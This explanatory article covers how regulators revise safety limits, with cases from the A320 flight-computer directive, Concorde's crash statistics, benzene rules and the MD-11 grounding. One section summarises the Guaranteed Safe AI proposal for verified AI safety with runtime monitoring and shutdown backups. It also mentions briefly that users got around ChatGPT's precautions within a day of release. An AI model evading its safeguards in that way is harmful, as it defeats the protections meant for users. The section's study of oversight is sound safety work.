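# Revising agreed safety limits when new hazards are discovered

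## What a safety limit is and why it has to be revised

A safety limit is an agreed bound on exposure, behaviour or operation that a regulated product or activity must not exceed. Examples are the maximum yearly dose of radiation, the maximum concentration of dust in factory air and the list of computers that an airliner may fly with. Regulators set limits using the evidence available at the time, and later evidence can show that a limit is too lax or too strict.

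The Airbus A320 family went through such a revision in November 2025. After an A320 pitched nose-down without a command, Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required operators to replace or modify the suspect flight computer before the next flight. Airbus estimated that around 6,000 aircraft might need the change, and by 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting for it.

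### Hazard, exposure, risk and limit

A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as the A320 flight computer whose data could go wrong. Exposure is how much contact people have with the hazard, measured in a suitable unit such as a dose, hours spent breathing a dust, or a number of flights. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. EASA described the A320 incident as a limited pitch-down with a brief loss of altitude. In the worst case, the elevator could move strongly enough to overload the aircraft's structure. That harm is so severe that even a very small probability of it is a serious risk.

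Most limits restrict exposure or operation rather than harm itself, because an inspector can measure a dose or read a part number before anybody gets hurt. Tightening a limit forbids something it used to allow, and loosening it does the reverse. The A320 order tightened a limit, because it grounded certain aircraft on the Sunday for carrying a computer that had been lawful on the Saturday.

Every safety limit combines a judgement about how much harm a given exposure causes with a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Suppose each unit of exposure to a substance adds 1 in 100,000 to a worker's yearly risk of death, and a regulator accepts an added risk of 1 in 10,000. The limit is the accepted risk divided by the risk per unit, or 10 units. If a better study then puts the risk per unit at 2 in 100,000, workers at the old limit turn out to face an added risk of 2 in 10,000, twice what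 the regulator meant to accept.

The study changes the estimate of harm, but the regulator still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. It can hold to the accepted risk and halve the limit to 5 units, keep the limit at 10 and accept the higher risk, perhaps because the substance has no substitute, or settle somewhere between. Harm from real hazards often does not rise in a straight line with exposure, which complicates the arithmetic but does not remove the need for a decision. In a dispute, it is easy to confuse the evidence with the decision. A company that objects to the cost of a tighter limit may attack the study instead, and a regulator may present its own choice as a finding.

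### Two ways to get a revision wrong

An agency can miss a hazard and leave a dangerous limit in place, or it can raise a false alarm and tighten a limit against a hazard that does not exist. These mistakes usually harm different people.

A missed hazard harms the people exposed to it. A witness before the US Senate's committee on health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) gave the example of combustible dust. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, had recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) write a rule to prevent dust explosions. Two years later, with no rule in force, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. The witness blamed slow rulemaking and testified that OSHA took on average seven years and nine months to adopt a standard. At that pace, a rule begun on the day of the recommendation would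 have arrived more than five years after the explosion, so OSHA would have needed a faster procedure as well as a prompt decision to regulate.

Operators and their customers pay for a false alarm. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 American A320-family aircraft might need the new computer or software. Three hours' labour on each would cost $255 per aircraft and $140,250 in total, with the price of parts unknown. The estimate excludes lost flights. The Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates until 8 December and JetBlue planned to cancel 20 flights, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus*. These measures would have had no safety benefit if the computer was not at fault, and when EASA issued its order, a preliminary assessment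 had identified the malfunction only as a possible contributing factor. But 22 people had already been injured in an incident, according to US investigators cited in FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*.

Acting on incomplete evidence can be reasonable, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *H* the harm that tightening the limit would prevent if it is, and *C* the burden that tightening imposes whether or not the hazard is real. Tightening is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If *H* is the loss of an airliner and *C* is a few hours' work per aircraft and disrupted travel over a holiday weekend, a small *p* is enough to justify tightening. The same *p* might be far too small to justify it for a chemical on which a whole industry depends.

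The calculation leaves out who is at risk and who bears the burden of reducing that risk. Airline passengers were in both groups, since they would have suffered the crash and did suffer the delays. At a refinery, the workers bear the risk while the owner pays most of the cost of removing it, so the two can agree on *p* and still want different limits. Timing also matters, because the bills for a false alarm arrive within days, whereas nobody can name the victims of a missed hazard until it has hurt them. An agency can make the same mistakes when deciding whether to loosen a limit. It may loosen the limit wrongly and expose people to harm, or never loosen it and keep imposing restrictions for a danger that may have been slight all along.

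### The ordinary route to a rule and the fast one

Because either mistake is harmful, agencies do not normally change binding limits without outside input. In the United States they ordinarily use notice and comment, a procedure Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule making* section (2023), an agency first publishes its legal authority along with either the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Interested people then send in written data, views or arguments. The agency considers them and adopts the rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

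The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the same procedure governs amendment and repeal, so an agency that wants to revise a limit has to repeat the steps it took to set it. Anyone with an interest may petition for a change. A rule that relieves a restriction is exempt from the statute's 30-day wait, so a loosened limit can take effect sooner after adoption than a tightened one.

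These procedures are meant to be fair to the people a rule will bind, by giving them warning and a hearing, and to let the agency learn of its errors before they become law. They also take time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that OSHA's standards between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years to develop. Experts and officials attributed this to growing procedural requirements, shifting priorities and a demanding standard of review in the courts. GAO also noted that the law requires regular review of certain air pollution standards but not of OSHA's standards, so old workplace limits can stay in force without being reviewed.

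The ordinary route can be faster than that. EASA proposed a permanent replacement for its emergency A320 order on 16 April 2026 and took comments for two weeks. The replacement, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), came into force on 22 July, 97 days after the proposal. But there was little left to dispute, because the new directive kept the emergency order's requirements and mostly clarified which computers it covered, and nearly the whole fleet already had the fix by then.

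Even 97 days is too long to fly an aircraft that may break up, so there is a faster route. An American agency may skip notice and comment if it finds "good cause", which means the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must include that finding and its reasons in the rule. The FAA skipped notice and comment for the A320 and invited comments afterwards. Courts read the exception narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, they are most likely to accept it when delay would threaten public health or welfare, and then only if the agency has documented the threat.

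Agencies nevertheless use the exception often. From 2003 to 2010, they issued about 35 per cent of major rules (roughly, those with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more) without a prior proposal, and claimed good cause for about 77 per cent of these, according to a GAO count cited by the Congressional Research Service. They therefore claimed good cause for about 27 per cent of all major rules, a figure that covers every subject, not only safety.

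Consulting after a rule is in force lets an agency act quickly, but it does not fully replace consulting beforehand. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, warned that comments made after a rule is in force are less likely to make an agency rethink its basic policy choices. Even if the agency does change its mind, it may be unable to undo the effects the rule has already had.

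### A limit with a proof attached

A regulator can ground an aircraft because it knows which part is at fault and what the part is for. It is harder to set such limits on AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a mathematical approach. They argue that developers of the most safety-critical systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, because tests can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

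The guarantee would rest on three components, which are easiest to see in one of the paper's own applications, an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it would relate molecular structures to disease.
- The safety specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not bring about, such as "reject any sequence that could help to produce a pathogen".
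- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. It might accept a proof that the chance of approving a dangerous sequence stays below one in a million, and the accepted proof or bound is the certificate.

An ordinary limit combines an estimate of harm with a judgement about what is acceptable. Here the estimate belongs to the world model and the judgement belongs to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the specification "encodes societal risk criteria", and ideally they would have people settle it by collective deliberation. If biologists discover that a harmless-looking family of sequences can yield a toxin, the world model is wrong, although the specification may not need to change. If a government decides that a one-in-a-million risk is too high, the specification has to change even though nobody has learned anything new about biology.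 In both cases the old certificate no longer guarantees what people care about, because it holds only relative to the model and specification behind it.

The reliability of a certificate therefore depends on the accuracy of the world model. According to the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee proved over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent, even if the proof is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest watching for signs in operation that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup system to bring things to a safe state if the main controller has to be switched off.

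One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The paper replies that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but it does not show that the resulting bound would be tight enough to be useful for a system that talks to millions of people. The paper also concedes that terms like "harm" are hard to formalise for such a system. Engineers already routinely write formal specifications for narrower tasks, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things.

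### When several parties own the limit

An agency changing its own rule has to hear objections and may have to defend itself in court, but it does not need the objectors' consent. When several companies or governments have agreed on a specification, however, each of them can refuse a change unless they settled in advance how to amend it.

Parties may have good reasons to refuse an amendment, because the original text was a bargain. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme at ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple works, listed as an open problem how to handle "irreconcilable differences" in what the parties want and how much risk they will tolerate. ARIA committed £59 million to the programme and funded six teams to study how specifications and verification might fit with social values and governance. Parties with different tolerances for risk can agree on what a new study shows and still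 disagree about the limit. An amendment also affects the parties unevenly, because one may depend heavily on the behaviour that the others now want to forbid.

When an amendment needs every party's consent, it becomes less likely to pass as the number of parties grows. If each of five parties had an 80 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, independently of the others, all five would accept it only about one time in three. (This is an illustration and not a forecast, because parties who look at the same evidence will not decide independently.) Requiring unanimity to tighten a limit lets a single holdout keep a dangerous limit in place. Letting any party tighten the limit alone avoids this, but it also lets one mistaken or self-interested party stop everybody's systems.

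Revising a shared specification also takes technical work that revising an ordinary contract does not. Such a specification appeals to Dalrymple and colleagues partly because parties who do not trust one another can all check the same certificate against the same text. A party that edits its own copy loses that common check. Every accepted change therefore requires verifying the affected systems again, in a way that all the other parties will believe.

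Revising a safety limit follows a natural order, whoever owns the limit. First, somebody has to judge whether the new evidence justifies a change. If the danger is urgent, the regulator or the parties issue an emergency order that takes effect before the usual consultation. An interim limit can then apply while the evidence is incomplete, and the permanent revision follows once there has been time to gather data and hear objections. Somebody other than the holder of the emergency powers should check that they have not been misused, because they allow the holder to act before hearing anyone. If the hazard turns out to be smaller than feared, the last step is to loosen the limit again.

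## Judging whether the evidence justifies a change: single disasters and accumulated statistics

Evidence that a limit is wrong may come from one disaster or from statistics gathered over years. Both are easy to misread, and so is a record with no accidents.

### What a clean record shows

If a machine has run 3,000 times without an accident, its accident rate may be zero, or it may be small and the machine has avoided accidents by luck so far. The useful calculation is how high the rate could be before such a record became implausible.

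Let *p* be the chance of an accident on each run, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without an accident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, an accident rate is implausible if it would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest plausible rate solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without an accident, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A machine with that accident rate would complete 3,000 runs without an accident about 5 per cent of the time.

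In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who have performed more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can say only that the risk is probably below 3 per cent. Showing that a risk is very low takes a much longer record. For example, it would take 3 million flights without a crash to show that an airliner crashes less than once in a million flights.

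The bound is a worst plausible case, and some statisticians object to treating it as a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for combining the clean record with whatever else is known. If experience with similar machines was worth one failure in 10,000 runs, for example, adding 3,000 clean runs would give an estimate of about 1 in 13,000, far below the bound of 1 in 1,000. But somebody has to choose what other knowledge to include, and a manufacturer and its critics may disagree about which machines are similar.

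### Concorde before and after its crash

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Air France and British Airways flew from 1976, went more than 24 years without a fatal accident. On 25 July 2000, a Concorde caught fire while taking off from Paris and crashed into a hotel, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground.

After the Concorde accident, press reports marvelled at how many years the aircraft had flown without a crash. *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (2000), in the AirSafe Journal, argued that they should have counted flights instead. The worldwide fleet of Boeing 737s made more flights every ten days than Concorde had made in its history, and nobody would admire the 737 for going ten days without a crash.

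BEA's *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse* (2002), the report of the French accident investigators, put Concorde's total at 83,941 flights. (Doyle, Moxon and Kingsley-Jones gave 76,000 in the trade press.) Just before the crash, the rule of three would have put the upper bound at about 36 fatal accidents per million flights. Learmount, in *Skies are safer, but the human factor still persists*, described a trend in losses of large jets that fell from about 1.5 to 1 per million flights between 1991 and 2000. Concorde's record of no fatal accidents was therefore compatible with a rate more than 20 times that of ordinary jets.

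The crash moved the observed rate from zero to about 12 per million. Don Phillips wrote in *With One Crash, Concorde Ranks Last in Safety* (2000) that Concorde had gone from the safest airliner to the most dangerous, "statistically speaking". But counting one crash instead of none raises the upper bound only from 36 to about 57 per million. A two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, which also sets a lower limit, runs from about 0.3 to 66 per million. The accident rate of ordinary jets falls inside that interval, and a fleet with that rate would have had roughly a 10 per cent chance of losing at least one aircraft in as many flights as Concorde made. The timing also biases the estimate, because people work out the rate just after a crash, when it is at its highest.

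The crash count alone could not show whether Concorde was unusually dangerous, and waiting for more data was impractical. At its average pace, the fleet would have needed almost nine centuries to make 3 million flights.

The investigators had much better evidence about tyres. A strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner cut one of Concorde's tyres, and a piece of rubber weighing about 4.5 kilograms hit the underside of the wing. The BEA concluded that the impact most probably displaced fuel inside a nearly full tank, and that the fuel pushed out a panel of the tank. The leaking fuel caught fire.

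Concorde's tyres had burst or deflated about once every 1,500 flights. The rate on long-haul aircraft such as the Airbus A340 was about one in 100,000, although the BEA warned that airlines do not report every case. Of 57 documented tyre failures before the crash, six had punctured fuel tanks and none had caused a fire. After the worst of these, at Washington in 1979, the manufacturer studied the danger and judged that the risk of fire was limited, partly because the holes and leaks were small. The authorities ordered stronger wheels and tyres, but tests in 1980 led to the conclusion that the underside of the wing needed no protection.

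The absence of fires was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 57 tyre failures without a fire are compatible with a fire in up to about one failure in 20. Six punctures are too few for this rule, but the full formula allows for a fire in up to 39 per cent of punctures. The improvements of the 1980s and 1990s made tyre failures rarer. Failures during take-off fell from 5.4 per 10,000 flights before 1982 to 0.6 after 1994, though the later figure rests on a single event. But the engineers had mostly studied small punctures, whereas the panel that came out in Paris measured 32 centimetres by 32.

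Within weeks of the crash, according to Learmount, French and British investigators recommended suspending Concorde's airworthiness certificates until measures were in place against the danger from tyre failures. They reasoned that the destruction of a tyre was, in the BEA's words, "a simple event which may recur", and that it had proved catastrophic before the crew could recover. They did not yet understand every detail, and even in 2001 test rigs could not throw a piece of tyre fast enough to reproduce the rupture. But they knew that a common failure could start a fire on any aircraft in the fleet, and that was enough to justify the recommendation. Concorde returned to service in November 2001 with lined fuel tanks and new tyres.

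### The case that disasters distort rules

Political scientists have long suspected that disasters get more than their share of attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are sudden, uncommon, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. A focusing event can move a problem up the agenda and strengthen groups that were already asking for change. Those groups don't get the same opportunity from a hazard that kills as many people one at a time.

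Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how attention to a danger can reinforce itself in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge a danger to be likely if examples come easily to mind. When some people voice alarm, others hear the examples more often and find the danger more plausible, while doubters keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. Activists, companies or officials can start such a cascade deliberately. This may lead to a costly rule against a small risk while larger risks get no attention. But a cascade can also form around a real danger, so it does not show that the alarm is false.

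Critics of disaster-led rules often cite the American requirement that airline pilots have 1,500 hours of flying experience. In February 2009, a turboprop operated by Colgan Air stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and 50 people died. The captain had responded to the stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. Victims' families campaigned for reform, and in 2010 Congress passed a law that in effect raised the minimum for a newly hired co-pilot from 250 hours to 1,500. The FAA put the change into effect in 2013, with lower minimums for military pilots and graduates of approved aviation courses.

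Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 flight hours when they crashed. The FAA's analysis of the rule could not find a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. The Pilot Source Study, a series of studies by university aviation departments, found that recruits with more hours did not generally do better in airline training. Those departments train pilots, so they have an interest in the result, and success in training is only a rough guide to safety in service. European rules let airlines hire co-pilots with around 200 hours, and fatal airline accidents are very rare there too.

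Defenders reply that Colgan had hired its captain when he had only about 600 hours, so the rule would have delayed his start. They also point out that no American airliner had a crash on that scale for almost 16 years, until one collided with an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025. That strong record cannot be credited to the hours requirement alone, because the same law led to better stall training and new rules on pilot fatigue, and crashes were already getting rarer before it passed. The evidence for the stall training is more direct, because the training addresses the captain's mistake.

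### What disasters reveal and what they make possible

Some disasters expose a danger that existing rules do not cover at all. In 1937 an American company dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as an "elixir". More than 100 people died. The law did not require companies to test medicines for safety before selling them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to replace the law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. It passed in 1938 and required companies to show that a new drug was safe before marketing it.

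In 1962 the remedy fit the disaster less closely. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer working under the 1938 law, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The scandal nevertheless rescued a drug bill that had grown out of hearings on high prices. The new law required proof that a drug worked, although the problem with thalidomide had been its safety. The requirement may well have been a good one, but it had to be justified on other grounds, because a disaster can win a bill the votes it needs without being evidence for everything in it.

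*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares how several countries responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Its cases do not show that disasters reliably lead to either good or bad rules. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power, while France and the United States kept their reactors and added safety requirements. All three governments were responding to the same accident, so their differences came largely from earlier politics and from how each interpreted it. This is evidence against the view that a disaster determines which remedy is adopted. Because the book covers famous crises, its cases cannot be used to estimate what share of post-disaster rules turn out well.

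### Benzene: tightening a limit on statistics

Benzene, a liquid used in fuels, solvents and plastics, never had a single disaster like Concorde's. It can cause leukaemia, but a worker's leukaemia looks like anybody else's and may appear years after the exposure, so only statistics could show that the limit was too lax.

The US limit from 1971 was 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm), which was meant to prevent blood diseases other than leukaemia. The Supreme Court opinion by Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, traces how the evidence grew. In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, saw a "distinct possibility" that benzene caused leukaemia. All known cases involved very high exposures, and NIOSH did not ask for a lower limit. By 1976 it considered the link conclusive,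 although it still lacked data on how risk varied with dose. In April 1977 it reported that workers at two rubber-film plants in Ohio had at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia.

OSHA, the workplace safety agency, then issued an emergency standard of 1 ppm. A federal appeals court blocked it two days before it was due to take effect. OSHA adopted 1 ppm as a permanent limit through the ordinary procedure in February 1978. Its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest feasible limit. It therefore asked for comments on whether industry could meet 1 ppm, not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

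The expected costs of lowering exposure for about 35,000 workers were $266 million in capital spending and about $200 million for the first year's operation. The first-year cost per protected worker was $1,390 in the rubber industry and $82,000 in the part of oil refining that produced benzene. OSHA had not estimated how much illness the spending would prevent.

The Supreme Court overturned the standard in July 1980. Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA must first find that the existing exposure poses a "significant" risk and that a lower limit would reduce it. He wrote that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from inhaling petrol vapour significant, but that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not qualify. The plurality did not require scientific certainty and allowed OSHA to err on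 the side of caution. The four dissenting justices objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty.

The requirement forced OSHA to separate the estimate of harm from the decision about how much harm to accept, and it took time to satisfy. eLCOSH's *What They Knew, When They Knew it*, a timeline from an occupational health library, reports that OSHA tried again in 1986 with several risk analyses and met no organised industry opposition when it adopted the standard. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) cut the limit to 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, from 10 December 1987.

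More than nine and a half years separated the two permanent rules. The Supreme Court had ruled by July 1980, and the government took the remaining seven years to prepare and adopt a new rule. Public Health Watch's *The science on benzene keeps getting scarier. Industry remains in denial* (2023) nevertheless blames an oil industry group for tying up the rule in court for nearly a decade.

*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* (Nicholson and Landrigan, 1989) estimates that benzene exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. It combines the number of exposed workers with dose-response figures from three studies. The range is wide because the three studies gave different risk estimates and few people had reliable exposure records. The total also includes harm to an estimated 370 workers exposed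 above the old limit of 10 ppm, whom a new limit would have protected only if it had been enforced. Even so, the lowest estimate is 30 deaths, and the range leaves out other fatal diseases that benzene causes.

By 1987 the case for tightening was much stronger than it had been in 1978. *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987) related leukaemia deaths to cumulative exposure and calculated that protection would rise exponentially as the limit fell. A union safety director who took part in the rulemaking recalled in The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016) that animal tests had also found cancers at doses comparable to the old limit. By his account, OSHA still predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm, but set the limit there on grounds of feasibility. That would be ten times the risk Stevens had given as an example of a significant one. NIOSH had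 argued for 0.1 ppm in 1986, but the limit was still 1 ppm in December 2023.

### Deciding whether an event warrants a change

After a new accident or study, an agency needs to know whether it understands the mechanism, whether other units share that mechanism, and how much exposure the count of events covers.

Knowing the mechanism matters most after a single event, because one event gives little information about the rate. The mechanism also shows which remedy fits. The Colgan crash supported changes to stall training more clearly than changes to total flying hours, and the sulfanilamide deaths directly supported testing for safety. An agency need not wait for a complete explanation if it can identify what could trigger the next accident, as the investigators did with Concorde's tyres.

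One accident is evidence about every unit that shares the mechanism behind it. Every Concorde had similar tyres beneath similar fuel tanks. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, involved the same flight-control software. A fault confined to one badly repaired aircraft would justify inspecting the others, but not necessarily a new limit for the whole fleet.

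Knowing people's exposure matters most when the harm is slow or common, because then no single case reveals its cause. Radiation limits draw on long-term studies of atomic-bomb survivors for this reason, and drug regulators search thousands of reports for side effects that occur more often than expected. An error in measuring exposure can be as serious as an error in counting cases. The 1977 report on the Ohio plants wrongly suggested that exposures there had generally been between zero and 15 ppm. Leukaemia cases among workers who had breathed much more benzene were still evidence that it caused the disease, but they could not establish how dangerous it was at 10 ppm, which OSHA needed to know.

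## Issuing an emergency order: aviation's airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to deal with a defect in a type of aircraft, engine, propeller or onboard equipment. It can require owners to inspect or repair the product, limit how they use it, or ground it. Each flight made without complying is a separate violation of the law.

In November 2025, authorities issued emergency directives, which take effect before any consultation, for two different problems. After an engine fell off an MD-11, a three-engined freighter, the FAA grounded the model for six months while engineers looked for the cause and developed a repair. When the A320's flight computer came under suspicion later that month, airlines made most of the fixes overnight because Airbus could already tell them what to change.

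### How the FAA issues an emergency directive

An FAA safety engineer begins a directive by preparing a worksheet, according to the agency's public guide, *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. Under section 39.5 of its regulations (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*), the FAA must then find that the product is unsafe and that others of the same design probably have the same defect or will develop it. So a crash caused by a bolt that a mechanic left loose would not normally justify an order to the whole fleet. But the FAA can make both findings without knowing what caused the defect.

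The procedure depends on how soon owners must act. The FAA ordinarily proposes a directive and takes comments. If owners must finish the repair in less than 60 days, the FAA considers prior consultation impracticable and publishes a final rule straight away, according to its *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. If they must act immediately, it issues an emergency directive. The 60-day threshold gives a fairly clear meaning to "impracticable", one of the legal grounds for good cause.

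The FAA sends an emergency directive by fax, letter or other means to all known owners and operators of the affected American aircraft. Under the principle of "actual notice", which the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains, the directive binds only the people who receive it, but it binds them immediately. For example, the MD-11 order that the FAA (2025) sent to owners was "effective upon receipt". To bind everyone else, such as someone who has just bought an affected aircraft, the FAA must publish an identical rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, which it normally does within 30 days.

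The published rule also contains the good-cause finding. The FAA regulation *May FAA change its regulations without first issuing an ANPRM or NPRM?*, in the eCFR, gives a response to a "safety emergency" as an example of when the agency can issue a rule without first asking for comments. The finding also exempts the agency from analysing the rule's effects on small businesses. The agency asks for comments only once the rule is published, and may amend the rule in response.

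An owner may ask to deal with the defect in another way or by another date. The FAA calls this an alternative method of compliance, and the owner may use it only after the responsible manager at the agency has approved it as acceptably safe. The owner must ask even if earlier modifications have already removed the defect.

When the FAA was rewriting its regulations, a commenter objected to that last requirement, arguing that the agency should not ground aircraft that earlier changes had made safe. The FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) that it cannot tell whether a change has removed the danger until the operator demonstrates that it has. Another commenter feared that FAA engineers would take less care in specifying which versions of an aircraft a directive covers if they could leave the complications to owners. The FAA's position makes sense in an emergency, when nobody has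 time to study every modified aircraft, but some owners will have to stop flying safe aircraft while they demonstrate that the danger is gone.

To change a directive, the FAA issues a new one that supersedes it. Owners then no longer have to comply with the old one.

### Grounding the MD-11 before anyone knew the cause

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976 was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu when its left engine broke off along with the pylon that holds it to the wing. The aircraft crashed just outside the airport. Three pilots and 12 people on the ground died (Muntean and Skores, *NTSB investigators pinpoint failed aircraft part from UPS crash last year*, 2026).

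On 8 November, the FAA prohibited all MD-11 flights until owners had inspected each aircraft and made any necessary corrections by a method the agency had approved. An engine and pylon had detached from one MD-11. The FAA did not yet know why, but it judged that the same could happen to other MD-11s and leave a crew unable to fly or land safely.

Six days later, the FAA extended the order to the related DC-10 and MD-10 because the structure that joins engine to wing is similar on all these types. It did not cite an accident on the DC-10 or MD-10. The FAA published the extended order as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) on 24 November, and it took effect on 1 December for anyone who had not received it directly. The agency took comments until 8 January 2026.

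The order grounded 167 American aircraft. The FAA wrote that it had no definitive data to estimate the cost of inspecting and repairing them. Grounding aircraft without a cost estimate is defensible for a few weeks when the alternative may be another crash beside a city. It becomes harder to defend the longer the grounding lasts, because an agency that does not know the cost cannot tell when it starts to outweigh the benefit.

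Later evidence supported the FAA's judgement that other aircraft were at risk. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported signs of metal fatigue and cracking in the housing around a bearing in the engine mount. Fatigue cracks grow under repeated loads, so other heavily used aircraft of the same design could have them too. UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s after the crash and found that a pylon bearing had shifted in three of them, according to the local news outlet Z93 Country (2026). A shifted bearing is not necessarily cracked, but three cases in 26 aircraft suggest that the problem was not limited to the one that crashed.

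In early May 2026, the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning the aircraft to service. (Boeing took over the MD-11's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997.) According to Vasile (*FedEx*, 2026), the procedure reinforces a support structure in the engine pylons, one of which failed in the crash. FedEx resumed MD-11 flights on 10 May, six months after the grounding, flying from Memphis to Los Angeles and Miami. Nearly two months later, four of its MD-11s were flying, and it expected to return the other 25 before the last quarter of the year.

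The aircraft could therefore fly again once they had an approved repair, even without an official explanation of the crash. On the first anniversary of the accident, LEX 18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reported that the NTSB was still investigating and had not issued its final report, which should state a probable cause. If the FAA had waited for that report, the fleet would have stayed on the ground for more than a year. The risk of acting sooner is that the final report may reveal a weakness that the repair does not address. The FAA allowed for this by calling its order an "interim action" and leaving open the possibility of further rules. It does not appear to have replaced the order since.

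### The warning that did not become a directive

The FAA grounded the MD-11 four days after the crash, but Boeing had known of bearing failures since at least 2011, when it wrote to airlines about four failures on three MD-11s. Boeing had concluded that such a failure would not endanger a flight, and called for visual checks at the normal five-year intervals.

An airline must obey a directive, but it can decide how to respond to a manufacturer's letter of this kind. UPS never required the detailed inspections that Boeing had recommended, which could have revealed the problem (Funk, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, 2026). UPS told the NTSB that it had relied on Boeing's safety assurance, and Boeing has acknowledged that it misjudged the risk. Evidence at the NTSB's hearing in May 2026 also suggested that many mechanics and key staff had never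 heard of Boeing's warnings (Quartz, 2026).

UPS also argued at the hearing that it could have inspected the bearings every day without detecting a failure. The NTSB's chair cut that discussion short as speculative. If UPS is right, a binding inspection order in 2011 might not have prevented the crash, and only a redesigned or reinforced part would have.

The FAA can issue a directive only after it finds that an unsafe condition exists. Boeing concluded in 2011 that the failures did not create one, so the FAA had no finding to act on, and the speed of the emergency procedure made no difference. It is still unclear what Boeing told the FAA about the failures. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported that the NTSB was examining correspondence between Boeing and the FAA.

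### Ordering a known fix for the A320

The A320 incident took place on 30 October 2025, on a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). EASA issued its emergency directive on 28 November, about four weeks later. By then, Airbus had analysed the event, identified a suspect computer and had a replacement for it. The FAA, by contrast, grounded the MD-11 within four days of the crash.

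Airbus first sent airlines an alert with instructions to make the change before the next flight. In the alert, Airbus (2025) warned that EASA was about to issue an emergency directive and might ground any aircraft without the change. EASA issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* the same day, and it took effect on 29 November.

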